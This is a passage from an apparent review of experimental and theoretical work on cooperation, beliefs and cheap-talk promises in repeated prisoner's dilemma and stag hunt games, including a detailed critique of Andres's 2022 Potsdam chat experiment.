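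Most groups, with 84 percent of subjects between them, had chosen a strategy that was almost the best available given their beliefs. Subjects who played tit-for-tat put the chance of meeting a partner who always defected at 8 percent. Those who always defected put it at 100 percent, which makes defecting the best choice at any discount factor. The exception was the 11 percent who always cooperated. They expected most others to do the same, and given that belief they would have earned more by defecting, so they may have cared about something besides their own earnings.

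In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2024) had 394 Purdue University students play 25 supergames with δ = 0.75 and the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment. Before each supergame, each subject picked one of ten strategies, and the computer played it out. In the first and last supergames, subjects also estimated what share of the others had picked each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates. These beliefs strongly predicted cooperation, varied with the payoff from mutual cooperation and became more accurate over time.

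In the first supergame, about half of the subjects picked a strategy with an expected payoff of at least 95 percent of the best available given their beliefs, and about a quarter picked the best one. One subject in the game with R = 32 held the belief on which δ_RD is based, expecting half of the others to always defect and half to play a stricter version of tit-for-tat. This subject chose to always defect, which agrees with the formula because the minimum belief in that game is 0.81, above the subject's 0.5.

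Such a belief was unusual, even among subjects with little idea what to expect. In the first supergame, 187 of the 394 subjects spread their beliefs almost evenly over the ten strategies. Six of those strategies open with cooperation, three open with defection and one chooses at random, so an even spread implies a 65 percent chance that the partner cooperates in the first round. A "maximally uncertain" player's belief about the partner therefore depends on which strategies the player has in mind, and need not be one half.

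Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, use the same data to ask where beliefs come from. In their model, a level-1 player assumes that others choose strategies at random and picks a good reply, while a level-2 player assumes that others are level-1 players. Allowing for some error, 69 percent of subjects fit at least one of these descriptions in the first supergame. The share fitting only level 2 rose from 20 percent to 33 percent by the last supergame, and subjects who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to fit only level 2. Beliefs thus seem to depend on reasoning about the game as well as on experience with other players.

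All of this evidence is correlational, and some of the causation may run from choices to beliefs. Aoyagi and colleagues asked subjects for their beliefs after they had chosen their moves, and most groups overestimated how many others played as they did. The subjects who always defected were certain that everyone else did too, when the true share was about 9 percent. Some of them may have defected for other reasons and then assumed that others would do the same.

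An experimenter can avoid this problem by fixing the belief. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Duffy and colleagues told subjects that they were playing a robot programmed with grim trigger. Subjects should then have been certain that their partner would play grim trigger, so only δ_SPE should have mattered, but they often failed to choose the best reply. Some people evidently misjudge the value of future cooperation even when they have no doubt about the partner. Telling people what to expect may therefore affect cooperation less than the formula implies. Andres, Bruttel and Nithammer plan an experiment that assigns different beliefs to different subjects, which would show how much of the relationship between belief and cooperation is causal.

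### The same threshold without a belief of one half

Andres treats the success of δ_RD in games without talk as evidence that p = 0.5 is a good assumption for players who cannot communicate. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013), one of the works Andres cites in support, explains that success differently. It shows that if the discount factor reaches the threshold, an equilibrium exists in a strategy called semi-grim. A semi-grim player cooperates after both players cooperated, defects after both defected, and randomizes if only one cooperated.

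To see how δ_RD can arise this way, suppose both players use semi-grim, and let s be the probability that each cooperates after a round in which only one did. Let W be the increase in a player's expected total payoff if the partner cooperates rather than defects in the current round.

Cooperating with a cooperator costs T − R now and raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round from s to 1. Cooperating with a defector costs P − S now and raises that chance from 0 to s. A player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in both cases if

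T − R = δ(1 − s)W and P − S = δsW.

Adding the two equations gives T − R + P − S = δW. To find W, take a player who defects in the current round. If the partner cooperates, this player gains T − P at once, plus δsW from the better chance of cooperation in the next round. The second equation says that δsW equals P − S, so W = (T − P) + (P − S) = T − S. Therefore

δ = (T − R + P − S)/(T − S) = δ_RD.

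At a higher δ, players can be slightly less strict and still keep each other indifferent. The probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation must then exceed the probability of cooperating after mutual defection by δ_RD/δ. If δ is below δ_RD, that difference would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so such an equilibrium exists only when δ is at least δ_RD.

Players in this equilibrium are indifferent between cooperating and defecting whichever the partner is about to do, so their belief about the partner's next move gives them no reason to choose one over the other. Cooperation could therefore jump at δ_RD even if no one holds a belief of one half or acts on any belief.

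Researchers dispute whether people play this way. Breitmoser argues that, in 17 treatments from earlier experiments, a mixed strategy best describes how most experienced subjects behaved after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five strategies without randomness, including always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, fit most behaviour exactly. After the first few supergames, these five strategies account for every move in 79 percent of cases where the supergame lasted more than two rounds.

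That reply is weaker than it looks for short games. Semi-grim players also cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after mutual defection, so the two accounts differ only in rounds that follow a one-sided defection. If a game has just one such round, one of the five strategies will usually fit whatever the player does. Long supergames are more informative because a random sequence is unlikely to match a fixed rule for many rounds, and the five strategies still fit most long supergames.

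Stated beliefs are harder to reconcile with semi-grim. If players were indifferent between cooperating and defecting, optimists would have no reason to cooperate more than pessimists, yet in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment optimists cooperated more than twice as often in the first round. The existence of an equilibrium also does not explain why cooperation keeps rising as the minimum belief falls further below one half. Both findings suggest that belief matters, but neither supports one half as the typical belief of players who cannot talk.

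The higher the players' starting belief, the less talk could lower the required discount factor. With S = 0, talk that raises belief to 0.9 lowers the required discount factor to 0.65. Without talk, players who started at 0.5 would have needed 0.90, while players who started at 0.7, as the average subject of Aoyagi and colleagues did in a more favourable game, would have needed 0.82.

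## Whether a costless promise to cooperate should be believed

Talk can lower the required discount factor only if a promise makes the listener more confident that the speaker will cooperate. But a player who plans to defect has reason to make the same promise, so a sensible listener may doubt it.

### Self-committing and self-signalling messages

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement of intent. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to carry it out. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who intends to carry it out wants the listener to believe it.

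Some messages pass both tests. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together but are driving separately, and Susan tells him which restaurant she is going to. If she thinks he believes her, she expects to find him there, so she goes. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because she would end up eating alone. A promise to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. The speaker earns more by defecting whether or not the listener believes the promise, and wants the listener to cooperate whether or not the speaker plans to keep it.

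In the repeated game, the natural promise is "I will play grim trigger." If δ is at least δ_SPE, a listener who believes this does best by playing grim trigger too. In the running example at δ = 0.75, a speaker who expects that reply earns 360 points by keeping the promise and 340 by always defecting, so the promise is self-committing. The promise is not self-committing below δ_SPE, because no belief about the partner justifies cooperating.

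The speaker also has to be confident enough that the listener believes the promise. Let b be the probability the speaker assigns to the listener believing it and playing grim trigger, and suppose that the listener otherwise always defects. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile for the speaker only if b is at least the minimum belief, which is 0.8 when S = 0 and 1/3 when S = 70.

The promise is not self-signalling at any discount factor, because even a speaker who plans to always defect wants to be believed. That speaker earns 340 points if the listener trusts the promise and plays grim trigger, but 320 if the listener defects too. The 20-point difference, T − P, comes entirely from the first round, so making the players more patient does not remove it. An honest speaker gains more from being believed (120 points when S = 0 and 50 when S = 70).

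Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusion about two firms, one of which proposes that both cut output. They add in a footnote that the proposal would be self-signalling if the punishment for cheating left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never tried to collude. The other firm might be able to inflict such a punishment by flooding the market. No such punishment exists in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a player who defects in every round earns at least P each time, whatever the partner does, and earns T in the first round if the partner trusted the promise.

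### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a listener should ignore promises of this kind. His example is a stag hunt in which each player gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. The supergame at δ = 0.75 ranks the outcomes in the same order, so the argument carries over:

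1. Whatever a player plans to do, that player earns more if the partner cooperates.
2. If a promise makes the partner more likely to cooperate, a player who plans to defect will make it, and so will a player who plans to cooperate.
3. A listener learns nothing about the speaker from a message that both kinds of player send.
4. The listener should therefore hold the same belief after the promise as before it.

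Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do." Charness (2000) quotes this passage in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* and also reports Harsanyi's 1995 statement that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to drop the priority he and Selten had given to higher payoffs and use risk dominance alone.

Comparing payoffs shows that players prefer a partner who cooperates, and a message everyone sends is uninformative by Bayes' rule. The weaker assumption is that a player has already decided to defect before choosing what to say.

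### Whether the speaker decides before or after talking

Farrell made this reply in 1988. He found Aumann's criticism compelling if a player chooses a move before choosing a message, but thought matters "rather unclear" if the message comes first.

*Believing when Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2015) models how a promise's credibility depends on whether the speaker has already chosen an action. One player speaks, and the listener believes the speaker whenever the speaker's incentives allow it. In the running example, a speaker who has not yet chosen can promise to cooperate, after which both play grim trigger and earn 360 points, or announce defection, after which both defect and earn 320. The speaker prefers to make the promise and keep it. A speaker who has already chosen to defect earns 340 points if the listener believes a promise to cooperate, but 320 after announcing defection, and so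 makes a false promise. The listener foresees this and ignores whatever the speaker says.

Schlag and Vida rule out babbling by assumption, so their model explains when a promise could be believed but not why anyone would start by believing it. A speaker who planned to defect can still change plans before the first move, and should do so if they have convinced the listener, since cooperating now earns more. Aumann's defector, if motivated only by points, must therefore doubt that the lie has worked. For example, with S = 0, a speaker who puts b at 0.5 expects 330 points from defecting and 300 from cooperating, and would still like b to be higher.

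Both sides can then be right, because either expectation is self-fulfilling. Players keep promises they expect others to trust and break promises they expect others to doubt. In a supergame the players make their first move after talking, which favours Farrell's view, but a listener cannot see when the speaker decided what to do.

### Agreements that players would keep if they trusted them

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, had already given a reason to honour some agreements. He studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. If the firms announce plans that form a Nash equilibrium, they carry them out, because no firm gains by deviating alone. Talk then helps the firms coordinate, but never completely, since each would rather be the one that enters.

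Players about to begin a supergame do not have that conflict, because both prefer mutual grim trigger to mutual defection. If they honoured every agreement that is an equilibrium, talk would bring full cooperation whenever δ is at least δ_SPE, and S would no longer matter. But Aumann denies that they have reason to honour the agreement to cooperate. Farrell's rule is also easier to defend in a game like his own, where Farrell and Rabin consider the players' announcements self-signalling.

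Catonini (2019), in *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning*, examines whether players who are inclined to believe an agreement would keep it. An agreement is credible if players can believe it while also believing that the others are rational, that the others believe it too, and so on. It is self-enforcing if players who reason this way are sure to comply. The players use forward induction, treating a surprising move as deliberate and inferring what the player who made it must have expected. If someone departs from the agreement, the partner still considers that player rational but concludes that the player never believed the agreement.

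In one of Catonini's examples, Ann and Bob earn 3 each if they do as agreed. If Bob departs from the agreement, Ann can reply harshly, which gives him 1 or 2, or generously, which gives him 5 or 6. An agreement that covers only their opening moves is credible but not self-enforcing, because Bob may hope for the generous reply. Adding the harsh reply to the agreement makes it self-enforcing. If Bob still departs, Ann can infer that he expects the generous reply, and the harsh reply is her best response to what he would then do.

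The same reasoning supports grim trigger. Suppose Ann and Bob agree on it at δ = 0.75 and Bob defects in the first round. If he had trusted the agreement, he would have expected to earn more by cooperating. Ann can conclude that he did not trust it. If she therefore expects him to keep defecting, her best reply is the punishment she announced. This assumes that they cannot renegotiate once the punishment has begun.

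Catonini does not model the conversation that leads to the agreement, and acknowledges in a footnote that Aumann disputes the usual view of such agreements. Andres cites Catonini for the assumption that agreeing to cooperate reduces players' uncertainty about each other but may not remove it. But in Catonini's model, players who believe an agreement start out certain that their partners will follow one of the agreed plans. A belief such as 0.9 is therefore Andres's own assumption. Catonini explains why players who trust an agreement would keep it, but not how much trust a promise should create.

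### Laboratory tests in stag hunts

Charness tested Aumann's conjecture with students in Barcelona, who played ten periods with changing partners. In each pair, one player marked their intended action on a slip of paper, and the other read it before both chose. Both earned 90 if they hunted stag and 70 if they hunted rabbits. If only one hunted stag, that player earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and the other earned 80. To maximize expected earnings, a player should therefore hunt stag only if they believe the partner will do so with a probability of at least 0.67, 0.86 or 0.88, respectively.

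Without messages, both players hunted stag in 16 percent of cases, and the rate fell as the session went on. With messages, both did so in 86 percent of cases, and the rate barely differed between the three versions. The minimum beliefs predict this, because senders who said they would hunt stag did so 94 percent of the time, which meets the minimum even in the riskiest version.

Charness then had senders choose their action before writing the message, and told receivers so. Both players hunted stag in only 38 percent of cases. Of the six groups, two hunted stag almost throughout and two soon gave it up. Treating each group as a single observation, Charness could not distinguish the results from those without messages. Farrell's point about the order of decisions so seems to matter to people, although receivers see only the message in either case.

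*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) gives less reason to believe promises. Its 160 subjects in Manchester played ten rounds, each with a different partner, and in the sessions with talk both players simultaneously announced their intentions by computer. Hunting stag together paid 1,000 points each, and hunting it alone paid nothing. In one game, hunting rabbits paid 800 whatever the partner did, so a rabbit hunter gained nothing by misleading the partner. In the other, which has the structure of Aumann's example, hunting rabbits paid 700 if both did it and 900 if the partner hunted stag.

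| | Rabbit hunter gains nothing from a lie | Rabbit hunter gains from a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunted stag, without talk | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both hunted stag, with talk | 70% | 18.5% |
| Pairs in which both announced stag | 148 | 130 |
| Pairs that then both hunted stag | 137 (93%) | 32 (25%) |

Subjects announced stag about equally often in the two games, so the difference came from what they did afterwards. In Aumann's game, talk even raised the share of pairs in which one player hunted stag alone, from 27 to 47 percent.

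Subjects there hunted stag 19 percent of the time without talk and about 50 percent of the time after both players had said they would. But given the payoffs, hunting stag was the better choice only if the partner was more than 87.5 percent likely to do the same, so a listener who knew the true odds should still have hunted rabbits.

Charness tested the same payoffs in Barcelona, with 24 subjects and one-way messages on paper, and both players chose stag in 84 percent of cases. Senders kept 89 percent of their promises, just above the probability at which choosing stag becomes the receiver's better choice. The gap between the two cities could be due to the one-way format, the use of paper or different expectations among the students, and Charness could not separate these explanations.

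Promises affected behaviour in both laboratories, contrary to Aumann's strongest claim, that they should have no effect. His reason for distrusting promises fits the evidence much better, at least in Manchester, where the share of agreements that pairs kept fell from 93 to 25 percent when a player could gain by lying.

Removing the incentive to lie does not guarantee cooperation either. Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which rabbit hunters earned 900 if their partners also hunted rabbits and 700 if they did not. In 18 of the 25 cases where a pair agreed on stag, both players hunted it. But fewer than half of all announcements were for stag, and players settled on hunting rabbits. Clark and colleagues suspect that 900 points was too close to 1,000 for people to bother trying for more.

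These were stag hunts played once with each partner, and players could see the benefit of matching in the payoff table. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defection looks best in the table for a single round, and players have to work out that cooperation can pay. It is hard to say how much this difference matters, but Charness's subjects behaved very differently in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with T = 120, R = 90, P = 70 and S = 10. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases and kept the promise in seven.

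### How much lying a listener can tolerate

Whether a promise changes a listener's decision depends on how often defectors make it too. Suppose that a listener starts with belief p₀ that the partner will play grim trigger. Partners who will do so always promise to cooperate. Partners who will always defect, whether from impatience or distrust, make the same promise with probability m. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief after hearing the promise is

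p = p₀ / [p₀ + (1 − p₀)m].

If defectors never promise, m is 0 and the listener becomes certain of cooperation. If they always promise, m is 1 and the belief stays at p₀, as Aumann argued. The table starts from p₀ = 0.5.

| Share of defectors who promise, m | Belief after a promise | δ*(p) with S = 70 | δ*(p) with S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
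| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

At δ = 0.75 with S = 0, the listener needs a belief of 0.8, so a promise is enough only if at most one defector in four makes it. With S = 70 the listener would cooperate without any promise. More generally, a promise is enough if

m ≤ p₀(1 − p*) / [(1 − p₀)p*].

A listener who starts out more trusting can tolerate more lying. With S = 0, the limit on m is 0.58 for a listener whose initial trust is 0.7, and 0.11 for one whose initial trust is 0.3.

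Substituting the new belief into the formula for the threshold gives

δ*(p) = [(T − R) + mx₀] / [(T − P) + mx₀], where x₀ = (P − S)(1 − p₀)/p₀.

The lying rate, the share of defectors who would promise to cooperate, multiplies P − S, the loss from being exploited. If that rate is one quarter, hearing a promise lowers the discount factor needed for cooperation by as much as cutting the loss from 80 points to 20 would without communication.

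Defectors who care only about points will not keep m that low. Suppose that only 10 percent of them promise. Listeners then trust promises and cooperate, so a defector who promises earns 20 points more than one whose silence reveals the plan to defect. Every defector would want to promise, and m would rise until promises stopped persuading anyone, which happens above 0.25 in the example with S = 0. If listeners differ in how trusting they are, at any lying rate some will be close to their own minimum belief, so defectors keep gaining from lying until m reaches 1. The required discount factor is then back at 0.90.

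Something other than points in the game has to keep defectors from making false promises. If listeners cooperate whenever they hear a promise, a false one gains a defector 20 points, so at least three in four defectors would have to dislike lying more than they value those points. They might feel guilty or fear for their reputation outside the game. Melis Kartal and Wieland Müller's model of talk in repeated games assumes some honesty from the start.

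The formula also takes the number of would-be cooperators as fixed, and under that assumption talk cannot raise the average belief that a partner will cooperate. With p₀ = 0.5 and m = 0.25, 62.5 percent of partners promise to cooperate, and listeners think each of them will do so with probability 0.8. The other 37.5 percent reveal themselves as defectors by not promising, so listeners give them a probability of zero. The average belief is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as before the talk. Average belief can rise and still be accurate only if talk makes more people willing to cooperate.

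Charness's counts suggest that this is what happened in the stag hunts. The table treats hunting stag as cooperating and hunting rabbits as defecting.

| | Senders who cooperated | Cooperators who promised | Defectors who promised | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message first | 91% | 99% | 63% | 94% |
| Stag hunt, action first | 47% | 99% | 66% | 57% |
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 78% | 79% | 10% |

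In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors promised to cooperate as often as cooperators did, so a promise was no evidence that the sender would cooperate. In the stag hunts, nearly two thirds of defectors promised to cooperate, whether they chose their message or their action first, although the message-first figure rests on only 30 choices. Promises were more reliable when the message came first mainly because far more senders went on to cooperate, rather than because defectors were more honest.

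## An experiment on whether talk removes uncertainty or only reduces it

Talk raised cooperation in Charness's stag hunts. Andres tested whether it also raises cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs from the running example, and related the results directly to δ*(p).

### What changing the sucker's payoff can reveal

Andres distinguishes three cases. Players who cannot talk treat grim trigger and always defect as equally likely, so p = 0.5 and the threshold is δ_RD. If talk removes all doubt about the partner, p = 1 and the threshold is δ_SPE. If talk removes only some of the doubt, p is between 0.5 and 1, so the threshold is between δ_SPE and δ_RD.

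Talk lowers the discount factor needed for cooperation whether it removes all doubt about the partner or only some of it, so a rise in cooperation is consistent with either. An experiment can distinguish the two by varying S, the payoff from cooperating when the partner defects, because S matters only to a player who still has some doubt. If cooperation after talk is lower at S = 0 than at S = 70, some doubt must have remained.

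But the prediction depends on players having different beliefs. At δ = 0.75, a player with p = 0.9 should cooperate in both versions of the game, because 0.75 is above both discount-factor thresholds (0.53 and 0.65). S changes the choice only for players with p between 1/3 and 0.8, who should cooperate at S = 70 and defect at S = 0. The experiment therefore tests whether talk leaves many people in that range. If S had no effect after talk, everyone might be certain, or might just have a belief above 0.8.

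Even certainty about the partner's strategy might not bring full cooperation. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), only 1 to 3 percent of the subjects who knew they were playing against a grim-trigger robot behaved exactly as the theory predicts in all their supergames.

### The experiment

Andres ran the experiment at the University of Potsdam in May 2022 with 132 students. Thirty played in each of three conditions, and 42 played in the fourth, which had S = 0 and no talk. Subjects in groups of six each played one supergame with each of the other five members, so they never met an earlier partner again and could not recognise one by their writing style.

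The screen labelled the two actions A and B, with A for cooperation. After each round the game continued with probability 0.75. In the two conditions with talk, a chat window opened for 60 seconds before the first round of each supergame, and the pair could write anything that did not reveal who they were. The window then stayed closed for the rest of the supergame.

In the first round of the first and last supergames, subjects chose an action and then used a slider to show how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. They did this before learning what the partner had done. Andres did not pay them for accuracy, partly because earlier work had found that paying for beliefs can change later choices. Subjects received one euro for every 180 points they earned in the game, and their average earnings were 14.83 euros, including a five-euro show-up fee.

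### Cooperation with and without talk

The table shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round of each supergame.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, S = 70 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |
| Talk, S = 0 | 87 | 83 | 73 | 77 | 70 | 78 |
| No talk, S = 70 | 53 | 43 | 50 | 53 | 53 | 51 |
| No talk, S = 0 | 36 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 22 |

Talk raised cooperation by 46 percentage points when S was 70 and by 56 points when S was 0. The increase was statistically significant in every supergame, including the first, so players did not need experience to benefit from talking. It also lasted beyond the opening move. Over all rounds, subjects cooperated 92 percent of the time with talk and 44 percent without it when S was 70, and 72 percent with talk and 15 percent without it when S was 0.

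The evidence that S still matters after talk is weaker. In the first supergame, the two conditions with talk differed by only three points. The gap grew to 30 points by the last supergame, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in the predicted direction about 3.5 percent of the time. For all five supergames together, Andres gives that probability as 5.5 percent, just above the usual 5 percent standard, and the revised paper rounds it to 0.05. Each of these conditions had only five groups of six, and members of a group influence one another, so the test has few independent observations.

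Andres writes that the results are much the same when all rounds count instead of just the first. This is only partly true of the gap between the two conditions with talk. In the third supergame, the gap is significant either way. In the fourth, it is significant over all rounds but not in the first round. In the last, it is significant in the first round but not over all rounds (p = 0.19). For all five supergames together, the p-value over all rounds is about 0.07.

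Andres preregistered the two predictions about S, recording them publicly before collecting the data, but did not preregister the predictions that talk would raise belief and cooperation. This matters little because the effect of talk is so large. The prediction about S after talk is the one that tests whether talk removes uncertainty or only reduces it, and it has the weakest statistical support of the predictions about cooperation.

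Lowering S reduced cooperation by 29 percentage points without talk and by 19 with it. The formula predicts a smaller effect after talk if belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But Andres does not test whether the two effects differ, and the percentages are hard to compare because nearly everyone cooperated at S = 70 after talk.

### What players said they expected

| | Mean belief, first supergame | Mean belief, last | Median belief, first | Median belief, last |
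|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, S = 70 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Talk, S = 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| No talk, S = 70 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| No talk, S = 0 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.01 or 0.21 |

The last entry differs between the two versions of the paper. Andres first gave the median as 0.73 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the revision gives 20.73. If the other statistics are right, the higher figure must be wrong, because no set of 42 answers on that scale can have a median of 20.73, a mean of 15.88 and a standard deviation of 25.51. So by the end, about half the players in this condition seem to have been almost sure their partner would defect.

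Talk clearly made players more optimistic. The assumption that players start from a belief of one half without talk fits only when S is 70, and then only roughly. When S is 0, the average belief without talk was 0.35 in the first supergame, before anyone had met a partner. Using 0.5 for both versions therefore understates how much talk changed belief in the riskier game (S = 0), where the average was higher with talk by 50 percentage points in the first supergame and 53 in the last.

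These answers also show that belief depends on S. In the last supergame after talk, average belief was 0.82 at S = 70, which gives a threshold of 0.55. At S = 0, average belief was 0.69, which gives a threshold of 0.82. The threshold would have risen only to 0.73 if belief had stayed the same. The difference in cooperation between the two versions therefore combines the direct effect of S with its effect on belief. Andres and colleagues later gave this as a reason to assign beliefs to subjects instead of asking for them.

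An average belief below 1 is weaker evidence that talk leaves some doubt than Andres takes it to be. A subject who is certain that the partner will cooperate can misplace the slider only downward, so careless answers would pull the average below 1 even if talk had removed all doubt. At S = 70, all 30 subjects cooperated in the last supergame after talking, yet the average belief was 0.82. Both caution and noise may contribute to that gap. At S = 0 the doubt was better founded, since 30 percent of subjects defected.

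### Why most players cooperated when the average belief was too low

Andres assigns a belief of 0.9 to players who have talked, based on the medians, but the first version of the paper pointed to 0.75 from the same data. With S = 0 this choice decides the prediction, because the minimum belief at δ = 0.75 is 0.8. A belief of 0.9 gives a threshold of 0.65 and predicts cooperation, while a belief of 0.75 gives a threshold of 0.79 and predicts defection. Andres settled on 0.9 after seeing the data, so its agreement with the cooperation rate describes this experiment. Whether 0.9 also works for other games and other kinds of talk is an open question.

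The average belief is harder to reconcile with how subjects behaved. With S = 0 it was 0.69 in the last supergame, and the corresponding threshold of 0.82 is above the δ that subjects faced. If everyone had held that belief, everyone should have defected, but 70 percent cooperated.

Much of the conflict disappears once beliefs can vary across subjects. The median belief was 0.85, so half of the 30 subjects held beliefs above the minimum of 0.8. Of those 15, 13 cooperated, compared with 8 of the 15 with lower beliefs. The standard deviation was 0.38, which is very large for answers between 0 and 1, so some players must have been deeply pessimistic.

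Suppose seven players were almost certain that their partner would defect, and the other 23 put the probability that their partner would cooperate at 0.8 or higher. Suitable values for those 23 would closely match the reported mean, median and standard deviation. The formula would then predict 77 percent cooperation, slightly more than the actual rate. Other distributions also fit, including some in which many players cooperated with less confidence than the formula requires, but the average alone is no reason to reject the formula.

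The median belief predicts what most players will do better than the mean does. If everyone follows the formula, more than half cooperate whenever the median belief is above the minimum belief. This rule correctly predicts the majority's choice in the first and last supergames of all four conditions. Using the mean instead mispredicts one of these eight cases, the last supergame after talk with S = 0.

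That success is less impressive because subjects stated their beliefs after choosing. Someone who has just defected may report a low expectation to justify the choice, and someone who has cooperated may report a high one. This would push the answers towards the two ends of the scale and make them agree with behaviour. It does not explain the two subjects who defected despite beliefs above 0.85, who may have hoped to exploit a partner they trusted.

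Small stakes could also explain some of the cooperation. A player with a belief of 0.69 and S = 0 expects to lose 11 points, or about six cents, by playing grim trigger instead of always defect. People may not respond to such a small difference, or they may value keeping their word more than that.

If players sometimes choose by mistake, S could affect their choices even when they all hold the same belief. At p = 0.9, grim trigger is worth 17 points more than always defect when S is 70 and 10 points more when S is 0. Both differences favour cooperation, but players who make more mistakes when the difference is smaller would defect more often at S = 0. At p = 1, the difference is 20 points for both values of S, so these mistakes would not produce an effect of S. An effect of S after talk is therefore still evidence of remaining doubt, though it need not mean that anyone's belief fell below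 0.8.

### The strategies players used

Andres also estimated which strategies best account for subjects' moves over whole supergames. The table gives the estimated percentage of subjects using each one.

| | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, S = 70 | 0 | 39 | 31 | 23 | 8 |
| Talk, S = 0 | 13 | 54 | 28 | 5 | 0 |
| No talk, S = 70 | 37 | 26 | 25 | 12 | 0 |
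| No talk, S = 0 | 79 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Talk almost eliminated the always-defect strategy, and most of the players who gave it up seem to have switched to strategies that punish defection. This supports using conditional cooperation in the formula. After talk, grim trigger and always defect account for 67 percent of subjects at S = 0 but 39 percent at S = 70. Adding tit-for-tat, which gives the same threshold as grim trigger, raises these shares to 95 and 70 percent.

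The estimate that 23 percent always cooperated after talk at S = 70 depends on which strategies Andres allowed. If correct, it would be a problem for the formula, because a partner who never punishes is worth exploiting. With a longer list that included more forgiving strategies, the share who always cooperated fell to zero. Instead, 22 percent appeared to defect only after the partner defected twice in a row, and another 22 percent appeared to give up for good only after three rounds with a defection. Players who always cooperate and players who are slow to punish behave identically until someone defects, which seldom happened in this condition, so they are hard to distinguish in the data.

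### What players wrote to each other

The 60 subjects who could talk produced 150 chats. Andres used software that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning, and averaged these lists over each chat. A second program sorted the chats into clusters without instructions about what to look for. In about half of the chats, players mostly agreed on A, with words such as "perfect", "super" and "clear". In nearly all the rest, they discussed both A and B, and often used the words "risk" and "trust". About two chats contained only greetings.

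Two student assistants who read the chats found similar categories but put 59 percent under simple agreement, compared with the program's 49 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifications match only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.61 between the assistants and the program for simple agreement and 0.62 for discussion. The average of 0.74 that Andres reports is higher because it gives the category of greetings-only chats the same weight as the other two, although it contains few chats, and the assistants and the program matched perfectly on it.

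Andres interprets talk about risk and B as a sign of doubt. With S = 0, players in the last supergame who had discussed both actions reported an average belief of 0.59 and cooperated in 56 percent of all rounds. Those who had only agreed on A reported 0.95 and cooperated in every round. In the first supergame, the two groups' average beliefs were 0.83 and 0.89 respectively, and the players who had discussed both actions cooperated slightly more.

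The averages imply that only about four of the 15 chats in that last supergame were simple agreements, so the comparison rests on roughly eight people. Mentioning B also doesn't have to express doubt, because a player who proposes grim trigger has to say that B will follow if the partner chooses B. And the players who brought up risk may have been those who already distrusted others after four supergames, in which case the conversation reflected their beliefs but didn't cause them.

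### A shift inferred from one discount factor

Andres kept δ at 0.75 throughout, so the experiment measured how many players cooperated at that value but not the δ at which each player would have switched. With S = 0, talk evidently moved the threshold of about half the players from above 0.75 to below it. Their new thresholds could be 0.74, 0.65 or 0.50. The 0.65 comes from putting a belief of 0.9 into the formula.

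The inference is even weaker with S = 70. The assumed threshold without talk is 0.67, already below 0.75, so a player with p = 0.5 should cooperate with or without talk. Yet about half of the subjects defected without talk, and almost nobody did with it. Greater variation in beliefs could explain this, as could players wanting more assurance than the formula requires. Running the same conditions at several values of δ would show whether cooperation begins at a lower δ after talk, and whether S changes that value.

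Andres and colleagues measured individual thresholds in an experiment that assigned beliefs but did not include talk. They told each participant that the chance of being matched with someone who had chosen grim trigger was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Participants then chose between grim trigger and always defect at nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of three games. A participant's threshold was the lowest discount factor at which they chose grim trigger. The experimenters matched participants after these choices, so the stated probabilities could be true. They implemented discounting by shrinking payoffs from round to round instead of ending the game at random.

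They finished collecting data in February 2024. Andres's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the resulting paper as a 2025 working paper and does not include the study of talk among the journal publications. The latest version of that study is the April 2024 discussion paper.

*Optimization Incentives, Learning, and Strategy Selection in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Andres, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer experiment, also without talk. It would keep δ at 2/3 and multiply the differences between payoffs by four, which leaves every threshold unchanged but increases the payoff players lose by making a mistake. The researchers expect players to learn the better strategy faster when more is at stake. This matters for Andres's comparison between S = 70 and S = 0, which changed both the threshold and the payoff lost by a mistake.

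## Talk when the discount factor is too low for cooperation

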